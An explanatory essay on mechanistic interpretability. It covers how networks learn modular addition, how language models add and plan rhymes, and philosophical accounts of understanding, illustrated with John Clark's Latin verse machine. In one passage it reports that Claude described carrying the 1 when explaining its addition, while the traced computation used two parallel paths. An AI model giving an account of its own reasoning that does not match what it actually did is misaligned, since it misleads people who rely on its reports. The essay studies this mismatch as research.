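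A Pizza network averages the two points on the dial instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 9 o'clock and 5 o'clock lies towards 7 o'clock, and the point halfway between 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to recognise the line. The method fails when the two points are exactly opposite each other, like 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on the line for every sum. With 113 numbers no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and for those the network needs its other frequencies.

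The frequencies vary too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers in earlier work used between three and eight frequencies, while simple networks without attention used all the available ones. It proposes a single abstract algorithm to cover the variants. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies that emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting parameters give some frequencies a head start.

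All these networks compute the same function, so we can't use the shortest program for that function to predict which algorithm training will find. Understanding one of the networks requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza and which frequencies it uses, and we can't infer either from the fact that it adds correctly.

The description length of the parameters can distinguish between such networks. DeMoss and colleagues tracked it while training transformers on arithmetic modulo 113. Ordinary compression gives nearly the same file size throughout training, because much of the information in a network's parameters is noise from the random start and from training. The researchers therefore rounded the parameters and simplified the matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, before compressing them. By this measure, complexity rose while the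 network memorised the training examples and fell as it began to get unseen examples right.

The networks' complexity fell only with regularisation, a change to training that discourages large or finely tuned parameters. Without it, the networks stayed complex and never learned to do the unseen sums. Nanda and colleagues also found no grokking without regularisation. They used the most common kind, weight decay, which continually shrinks all the parameters. In their network, the Clock mechanism grew gradually alongside the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only once weight decay had removed the memorised answers.

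This counts against the idea that gradient descent finds simple solutions by itself. The networks first learned a memorised solution that already fitted the training data perfectly, and they moved away from it only because the training recipe penalised it. Even weight decay didn't lead to the simplest parameters, since DeMoss and colleagues added noise and a penalty on the complexity of the matrices and got networks that could be compressed further.

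### How language models add

A language model learns addition along with everything else in its training text. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take grokking as a sign that next-token prediction can produce compact general rules, but stress that in language models these rules coexist with memorised text and rough heuristics. Research on addition has found a similar mixture.

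In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which gives a number's overall size, with several circles. One circle repeats every ten numbers, so position on it gives the last digit. In the model they describe in most detail, the feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert that into scores for the next token. The helix for $a+b$ has nine parameters, yet at some layers it fitted the activations better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

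They conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, and Gyges relies on this account. Their main evidence is the helix for $a+b$, which the Clock algorithm would produce. But another method could produce the same helix, so it is less clear that the models use the Clock algorithm to compute it.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward steps, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with certain digits. One raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and Nikankin and colleagues class it partly as a detector of results between 4 and 6. No single neuron does the sum, but the active neurons together raise the score of the right answer more than that of any other answer.

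The two findings may be compatible. A neuron that is active whenever the result ends in 5 can be described as a simple heuristic, but we would also expect such a neuron if later layers read positions off a circle of ten.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced one sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the second leaves only 95. The model also used the last-digit table in text with no written sum, for instance to predict the year of a numbered journal volume.

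When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The traced computation did not follow these steps. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to add from text that contains sums and their answers, and next-token training doesn't require its explanation to match its computation.

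As a program, carrying is probably simpler than Claude's method, and it works for numbers of any length. But it goes through the digits one at a time from right to left, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers and often has to produce a short answer as a single token. Two quick parallel paths may suit those limits better, just as a predictor without time to apply a rule step by step may need a longer program. Even so, nobody has shown that Claude's mixture is the simplest possible solution.

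### A simple solution that training misses

Next-token training can also miss a simple solution that the network can represent. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) constructed an example in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. In their task, several separate paths lead out from the centre of a star-shaped map. The network reads a list of the connections between neighbouring points, in random order. It is then given the centre and the far end of one path, and has to write out that path from the centre.

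An easy way to do this is to start at the far end, follow the connections back to the centre, and write the result in reverse. The way back involves no choices, because each point has only one connection leading inwards.

During training, however, the network is given the correct earlier points whenever it predicts the next one. Once it has the first point after the centre, it can find each of the others by looking up a single connection, without using the destination. It learns this shortcut quickly. After that, only the first point still causes much loss, and the network would have to learn the whole backward search from that one token. It doesn't learn the search, and picks the first point at random instead. With five paths, it picks the right one about a fifth of the time, and otherwise it follows a wrong path to the end.

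The obstacle disappeared when the researchers trained the network to write the path backwards, from the far end to the centre, because the network could then find every token with a simple lookup. The maps and paths were the same as before, so the order of the tokens made the difference.

This task is artificial and doesn't show how often ordinary text causes the same problem. Rhyming verse has a little of the same structure, since the end of a line affects which earlier words are suitable. But a line usually has several possible rhymes, so a network can learn to rhyme gradually, whereas doing half of a backward search doesn't help it choose a path.

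### What "simplest" can mean for gradient descent

Gradient descent improves the parameters it already has in small steps, rather than comparing complete solutions and choosing the shortest. If the solutions it finds are simple, they are simple in a relative sense. They tend to be functions that many parameter settings produce and that a network can reach through a series of partial solutions, each better than the last. The star-shaped map had no such series in the forward direction, and the series for modular addition went through memorisation first.

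Gyges's claim that training finds the simplest solution is false unless it is limited to solutions the network can reach. With that limit, it seems about right for small networks with suitable regularisation, but nobody has tested it directly on a whole language model.

This affects the rest of Gyges's argument, which considers how complex the simplest solution must be. If training doesn't find the simplest solution, that complexity is only a minimum for a model of the same accuracy. A real model may also contain duplicate methods, and memorised sums that a rule would cover, which make a full description longer. But an explanation could leave many of these out. When Nanda and colleagues removed the 95% of frequencies that their explanation of the network left out, the network performed slightly better.

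## What counts as understanding a system

Gyges's last claim was that there may be no such thing as understanding a solution if nobody can hold all its details in mind at once. None of the main accounts of understanding in the philosophy of science requires a person to do that. But they differ on what understanding does require, so someone can meet one standard and fail another. The differences are easiest to see with a machine that people understand completely, such as one that composed verse.

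### Clark's Eureka

In 1845, visitors to the Egyptian Hall in London could pay a shilling to watch a wooden cabinet produce lines of Latin. John Clark, a printer from Somerset, had spent 13 years on this machine, which he called the Eureka. It still works, and Sharples (2023), in *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine*, describes the mechanism:

1. Six wooden drums sit in a row, one for each word of the line. Rows of stiff wires stick out of each drum. Each row spells one word, with one wire per letter.
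2. Behind the front panel hang 47 wooden staves, each with the alphabet written down it. When the machine starts, the staves sink until they rest on the wires. A long wire stops its stave early, so a letter near A shows in the window. A short wire lets the stave fall further, towards Z.
3. The staves rise again, and a catch kicks each drum into a spin. A roller stops the drum with another row of wires on top. How far it spins depends on things like friction and temperature, so nobody can predict the next line.

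The drums supply an adjective, a noun, an adverb, a verb, a noun and an adjective, in that order. All the words on a drum are meant to have the same pattern of long and short syllables. The six patterns are long-short-short, long-short, short-long, long-long-long, long-short-short and long-short. Whichever words come up, together they make a dactylic hexameter, the metre of Virgil. Clark translated one result, "Martia castra foris praenarrant proelia multa", as "martial encampments foreshow many oppositions abroad".

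The drums hold 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 words, but "foris" appears twice on the third drum. The machine can therefore produce 15 × 16 × 16 × 18 × 19 × 20 = 26,265,600 different lines. At about a minute per line, it would need 50 years to show them all, even if it never repeated one.

Clark claimed that the machine could produce nothing but hexameters. The mechanism works as he intended, but he made a mistake in his Latin. As Sharples notes, three of the words, "puto", "cito" and "mala", have syllables of the wrong length. Leaving them out gives 15 × 16 × 14 × 18 × 19 × 19 = 21,833,280 lines, so about 17% of the possible lines contain at least one of them.

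### Grasping a correct explanation

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view. On this view, a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it.

The explanation has to be correct, because a person can grasp a wrong one just as clearly. Young-earth creationists explain the Grand Canyon by a great flood. They may grasp every part of this explanation, but they don't understand how the canyon formed. Strevens does allow explanations that simplify. The ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, though they aren't zero. He reads this as the true claim that those forces make no difference to the law the model explains.

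Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that it is correct. Suppose someone knows Newton's laws, and a reliable source has told them that these laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but they can't see how. Strevens says that this person does not understand Kepler's laws. The later *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens 2024) treats grasping as recognition. Roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it.

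Anyone who has followed the steps above understands why the Eureka shows a particular line. Its drums stopped with certain wires on top, and the lengths of those wires determined the letters.

A language model's parameters and the text so far entail the probabilities for the next token, and anyone with a computer can confirm this. But nobody can follow the billions of steps in between, so we are all like someone who has heard that Newton's laws entail Kepler's but has never followed the derivation. More facts about the parameters wouldn't help, because we already have them all.

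Strevens's view also explains what is wrong with Claude's account of its addition. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but the traced computation went differently. Someone who believes Claude's account therefore doesn't understand why Claude answered 95, even though the account is clear and leads to the right answer.

### Seeing the consequences without calculating

de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, start from the theories that scientists use. They argue that what makes a theory intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. Their test is whether scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls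 harder and more often.

The Eureka passes easily. Someone who has seen the staves and the drums knows that no line will contain a W, because the staves have none, and that the verb will always come fourth.

People can partly pass this test for a language model. Someone who thinks of an untuned model as a predictor of existing text can see, without running it, that it may answer a question with more questions, as in a printed list of questions. This follows from a theory of the training task, but, as the line-break result showed, the task does not determine the mechanism. So people can pass this test for a good deal of a model's behaviour without being able to explain, in Strevens's sense, why it wrote a given line.

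Strevens thinks a test of ability is too strict in some cases and measures something else in others. Many people understand the tides although they could never have worked out the explanation themselves. He therefore distinguishes understanding why something happens from understanding a theory, which means being able to use it to explain things. Historians of chemistry understand the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were once supposed to release, but the chemists who believed in it did not understand why things burn. The distinction seems right, but it doesn't help much with language models, because nobody has a general theory of the learned solution.

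### Recovering a lot from a little

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less, mainly the rules of the system and the general shape of the proof, and can rebuild the rest.

Wilkenfeld builds his definition on this contrast. One person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. The person needs both the representation and a way to derive the information from it.

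A complete list of the Eureka's lines would contain about 158 million words. Someone who remembers the 104 different entries on the drums, and the rule "take one from each drum in order", can produce every line. If they also know the syllable patterns, they can see that "flumina" ("rivers") would fit on the fifth drum, which they couldn't work out from the word list alone.

Wilkenfeld says that the compressed representation has to be one that a person can unpack. Compression alone is not enough, since nobody understands a text better by looking at a zip file of it. This requirement raises a problem for scientists who rely on computers. He says that they still understand what kind of result to expect, how to use the computer to get it, and what earlier calculations showed, though someone who knows only which button to press understands very little.

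That means knowing the training recipe isn't enough to understand a language model. The recipe is much shorter than the finished parameters, and a company with enough hardware could use it to produce a similar model. But nobody can work through it in their head to learn anything about the clover in the bee poem.

Wilkenfeld also has a reply to Gyges's worry. Any understanding of a complicated thing has to fit into a human mind, so it must be simpler than the thing. Physicists understand heat, for example, without tracking the vast numbers of moving molecules involved. Similarly, a person could understand a model without holding all its details in mind, if they had a short representation from which they could recover enough of what matters. Gyges could still be right that no such representation exists, but that would need a separate argument.

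### Answering what-if questions

Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation should show both that the result was to be expected and how it would change if the conditions changed. He describes the second requirement as answering "what if things had been different" questions. A review of his later book, *Making Things Happen*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies the possibility of intervention as the core of his theory. This suggests a rough measure of understanding. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, a person understands a thing better, other things being equal, if they can predict it more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances. It adds that prediction is not sufficient, because scientists also need to be able to explain.

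Some what-if questions about the Eureka are purely mechanical. If someone shortens a wire, one letter of one word moves towards Z and nothing else changes. If someone jams the sixth drum, every line ends in the same word, and the number of possible lines falls by a factor of 20.

Others require some Latin. Suppose someone replaces "castra" with "arma" ("weapons"), which has the same syllable pattern. In Latin verse, a final vowel usually drops out before a word that begins with a vowel, so a reader would pronounce "fervida arma" as "fervid' arma" and the line would lose a syllable. Clark's word lists avoid this because no word that can follow a final vowel begins with a vowel. With "arma" on the drum, the machine would run exactly as before, but the lines containing it would no longer be hexameters, which someone who understood only the gears would not predict.

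Language models are unusual in that anyone who has one can answer almost any question of this kind by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can change any part of a network as precisely as they like and repeat the experiment perfectly. But a person who has to run the model every time can't say in advance what will happen. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of the exceptions, because researchers can predict what the model will write about when they force the feature to a high value.

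### Levels of description and kinds of opacity

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a machine that processes information has to be understood at three levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks, and the levels also fit the Eureka.

| Level | What it covers | The Eureka | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The task, and why the method suits it | Produce varied lines of hexameter | Predict the next token |
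| Algorithmic | The representations and the steps | Choose one word at random for each of six positions | Mostly unknown |
| Implementation | The physical realisation | Drums, wires and staves | Matrix multiplications on computer chips |

People know a great deal about the task language models perform (the top level) and the hardware they run on (the bottom level), but they can't infer the method a model uses (the middle level) from either. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks had the same task and ran on the same kind of hardware, but they added numbers by different methods.

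People can disagree about the middle level even for a machine whose mechanism is fully known. In 1845, P. A. Nuttall wrote to the magazine *The Athenaeum* that a schoolboy could do what the Eureka did by writing words on slips of paper and drawing one from each of six piles. Clark replied that his machine composed from separate letters, not ready-made words. Sharples agrees with Nuttall on the facts, since the drums hold a fixed set of words, but adds that the letters let Clark re-program the machine by changing the wires. Nuttall's description is enough to work out which lines can appear, but it gives the wrong idea of what happens when someone bends a wire. Whether his description or Clark's is better depends on which changes a person wants to predict.

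Paul Humphreys, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Gyges suspects that language models are essentially opaque to humans.

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three things a person might know:

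- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of how the program actually ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A person who opens the back of the Eureka can have all three kinds of transparency. The developers of a language model can read its code and record a run in full. Whether they have functional transparency depends on what "the algorithm" means. They know the general procedure, which they wrote as part of the training recipe, but not the algorithm that the trained parameters carry out.

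### The engineer's standard

The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a much higher standard. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. According to the supplement, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the complete meaning of every number the program contained or generated, and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would affect its play. The supplement estimates that all interpretability research so far has achieved less than a thousandth of this understanding for modern AI, but notes that nobody calculated the figure.

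A demonstration by the research lab Transluce shows how far apart the standards can be. In 2024, people noticed that language models often claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce looked at which activations were strong when a small Llama model made this mistake. Some had previously been strong in texts about the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. They had understood something about the mistake by Woodward's standard, because they could say what would change it. But they were still far from meeting the standard of Deep Blue, because they knew only what the activations were associated with, not everything they meant.

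The supplement complicates this standard with another example, a car's differential, which lets the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds in a corner. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an explanation in terms of quantum fields would be useless to them even if it were correct. A description of a language model's arithmetic is likewise correct but at too low a level to be useful.

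But if the useful parts of a network are larger than single numbers, each number may not have a complete meaning of its own. Nanda and colleagues explained their addition network very well in terms of angles and frequencies, which are spread over many parameters. Deep Blue's numbers had separate meanings because people had to write the program and keep track of it, whereas gradient descent can set parameters without giving each one a separate meaning. A network can therefore be understood even if its individual numbers have no names.

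Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a more modest test of meaning, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent. The Golden Gate Bridge feature carries information about the bridge, and it misrepresents an unrelated text when researchers force it to a high value there. To check that the model normally uses the feature, researchers would remove it and see whether predictions about the bridge get worse.

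### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Experiments on the parts of a machine can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine whose workings were already known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for an animal's behaviours.

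In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. These transistors do small general jobs, such as parts of addition, and a game fails if it happens to depend on one of them. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have mistakenly reported an area specialised for Donkey Kong. The other methods, which included looking for correlations between transistors and for rhythms in their overall activity, also found patterns, but none of the methods led to a description of the chip that an engineer would recognise.

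Each of those single-transistor results was a correct answer to a what-if question, so the experiment is evidence against treating a collection of such answers as understanding. It leaves open whether another method could have worked, and engineers do have a successful explanation of the chip. Kording and Timothy Lillicrap later argued that an understanding of a neural network would have to be compact.

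Similarly, if removing a feature ruins a language model's rhymes, the feature might represent rhyme, or it might do some general job that rhyming depends on. Researchers would have to check what else the removal damages.

### A definition of mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to define the kind of explanation that interpretability researchers are looking for. They set four requirements:

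- The explanation is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

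They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. Carrying the 1 is a behaviourally faithful explanation of how Claude got 95, but the traced paths show it is not explanatorily faithful.

By this definition, a copy of the network would be a perfectly faithful explanation of it, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network, so faithfulness can't be the only aim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that people can understand, and conjecture that these exist for everything important in a network.

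The model-level requirement also leaves part of the bee poem unexplained. Separate code picks the tokens, partly at random, so an explanation of this kind could show why "clover" was likely, but not why it appeared in this poem and perhaps not in the next. For the Eureka, this would be like explaining the drums but not the kick. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that their approach has limited power where a model is one part of a larger system.

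A more basic objection is that a network may not have one true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does, and call it the ur-explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reject the assumption that there must be a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, produce finer or coarser features depending on how researchers set them up. Many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and his co-authors reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and they would judge a division of a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

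The two positions are closer than they look. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on what a person already knows, what they want to do, and how much precision they need. Even if a network's causes are fixed, there can be several good ways to summarise them, just as Nuttall and Clark each had a good summary of the Eureka. But if so, some disagreements between researchers about "the" features of a model may have no right answer.

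### What makes one explanation better than another

Other disagreements do need to be resolved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams who studied the same task and gave explanations of the same model that could not both be true. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), lists properties they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They call these explanatory virtues and take them from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

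| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the existing data probable |
| Precision | It narrowly limits what data to expect |
| Prior probability | It is plausible given what people already know |
| Descriptiveness and power | It accounts well for single observations, actual or expected |
| Co-explanation and unification | It accounts for observations better together than separately, again for actual or expected data |
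| Consistency | It contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It succeeds on new data |
| Falsifiability | It leads to testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It draws on general principles |

Several of these have exact definitions. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, co-explanation is

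$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E) - \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid E)$$

Suppose ten lines from the Eureka all begin with "Impia", and someone suggests that the first drum has jammed on an unknown word. Under this explanation, "Impia" has a probability of 1/15 in any single line. But once it appears in one line, it must appear in the other nine, so the probability for all ten is still 1/15, rather than the $1/15^{10}$ it would be if the lines were independent. The co-explanation is $\log_2 15^9$, or about 35 bits.

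An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is its complexity. A hundred lines from the Eureka can serve as an example. Spelling out the drums' 104 entries takes about 3,000 bits, and each line then takes about 25 bits, so the formula gives roughly −5,500. An explanation on which the machine picks letters at random is very short, but each line takes about 175 bits, for a total of roughly −17,500. Adding "and it prefers warlike words on Sundays" to the first explanation would make it longer without making the lines more probable, so the score would fall.

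Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They then rate four current methods. Grouping inputs by similar activations fails because it reveals no causes. Sparse autoencoders can find features that hardly affect the output, so a researcher could change those features without making the explanation fit worse. Circuits are causal and testable, but researchers mostly study them one at a time and have few general laws about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest. In this method, researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how well the network performs, and a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a stronger guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to do this usefully for much larger models.

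These ratings are the judgement of two people, who acknowledge gaps in the list. The virtues can conflict, and the field has no agreed measure of simplicity, although the two people consider it one of the three most important.

Simplicity is also a doubtful sign that an explanation of a trained network is true. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude and found that it adds numbers using two parallel paths. Carrying the 1 is a simpler method that also gives the right sum, so someone who had only Claude's answers and a preference for simplicity would have chosen the wrong explanation.

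## What has been found inside models that write rhyming lines

A model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet by improvising, choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could plan, representing a rhyme early and writing a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which one it uses, as they did with the Clock and the Pizza.

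*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, such as a rhyme, before reaching it. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words in between. If a model plans only forward, it represents the rhyme early, but this doesn't affect the words it writes before the rhyme.

### A stand-in that people can read

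The best-known evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model, taking the most probable token at each step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

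Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for the model, called a replacement model, out of parts that are easier to name:

1. They trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward steps. In its simplest form, it takes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ that enter a feed-forward step and computes a list of features $\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$. It then estimates the step's output as $W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$. Training keeps most of the features at zero on any given text. Claude's transcoder had 30 million features, and it was a "cross-layer" one, in which a feature can also contribute to the output of later layers.
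2. They named features by looking at the texts in which each one was active.
3. They did not replace attention. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and held them fixed.
4. They added "error nodes", which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. Nobody can interpret these, but they show how much the features leave out.

With attention held fixed, the researchers could calculate how much each feature directly adds to each later one. As an invented example, if a feature for a certain rhyme has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to a feature for "rabbit", the connection between them has a strength of 3. A diagram of these connections, from the prompt to the output, is called an attribution graph. The researchers removed the parts with little influence on the output and grouped similar features by hand.

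An attribution graph describes the stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the same features in Claude and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

### What was active at the line break

The researchers started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes backwards. They expected to find features for sound and features for meaning coming together at the end of the line. Instead, an important part of the circuit was at the newline token, which marks the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second:

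- Features on the word "it" activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" or "et".
- The rhyme features activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
- The "rabbit" features activated others, at the end of the second line, that raised the probability of the token "rabbit".

The full circuit also had features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab", which helps explain how the model found a rhyme for both "grab" and "it".

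Two candidate endings were active at once, so the model had not simply selected "rabbit" at the line break. This is closer to the ideal predictor, which can assign probability to several endings.

The researchers then traced what led the model to write "like", three words before "rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break had contributed by activating features that are normally active before phrases such as "like a". It makes sense to compare a hungry person to a rabbit but not to a habit, so this effect on "like" is evidence of backward planning, in which the planned last word influences the words before it.

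### Changing the last word in advance

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the comparison disappeared. Maar and colleagues quote one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they did it at the newline.

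They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit".

The 70% figure counts only last words, so it doesn't measure how often the rest of the line led up to them. The mention of a meadow leads up to "green", but another printed example, about a bot named Claude, reads "who tried to be helpful and green". A model that had merely been forced to end on "green" might write the same line.

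Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say either their transcoder lacked the right features or the model doesn't always plan. Across all the tasks they studied, attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic adds that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours to analyze, and that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

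Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because they don't have its parameters. They have looked for planning in open models instead.

### Whether other models write towards the rhyme

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a general test that doesn't depend on rhyme. A feature counts as a plan for a later token if it meets two conditions:

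- The later token is among those whose scores the feature raises most.
- Weakening the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the planned one, and removes the planned token from the output.

The researchers applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both conditions at any point in the line. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when "habit" was the next word. The circuit for that word had about 26,000 features, including a group for sounds and a group for compulsion, which was active on words like "must" and "had to grab". The researchers' working hypothesis is that sound and compulsion together selected "habit" at the last moment. Anthropic had expected to find this kind of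 last-moment selection in Claude.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which is item 1 in code because counting starts at 0. A feature for this later "1" helped cause the model to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers weakened the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program no longer worked. Of 60 tasks the model could solve, the test identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the rest.

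This test requires a feature that points to a particular word. A model that represented only the sound of the rhyme and wrote towards any word with that sound could fail it. Maar and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the finished lines. They had a model write a couplet, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the last word again. After a first line that ended in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the words before "trick" lead towards that rhyme, the model should choose a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance, even without "brick" in its input.

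All 23 models they tested did this, from one billion to 32 billion parameters. However, the two lines of a couplet usually share a subject, and a subject can suggest a rhyming word without any planning. The researchers therefore also changed the rhyme inside the model while keeping the first line the same. They took first lines that ended in different rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", and averaged the activations at the end of each group. The steering vector from one rhyme to the other is

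$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{sick}})$$

where each $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is an average over 85 lines. Adding $\mathbf{s}$ at one token of a new line that ends in "-ick" should make the model rhyme with "pain". The researchers used ten rhymes and generated 1,000 couplets for each pair.

In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme had appeared without steering. Steering also changed the earlier words in the line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When the models had to supply the last word again without seeing the first line, the lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. This is good evidence that many models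 do at least some backward planning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found less planning than the Claude study, which Ameisen also worked on. Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of the Qwen-3 model, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and began with planning just one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely.

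Researchers gave five models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. At the end of the first line, the researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning ahead.

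To test for backward planning, researchers took second lines that a model had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each line and had the model complete it while steering the model towards that rhyme. The model succeeded equally often with both sets of lines, so the words written under steering hadn't made the new rhyme any easier to reach.

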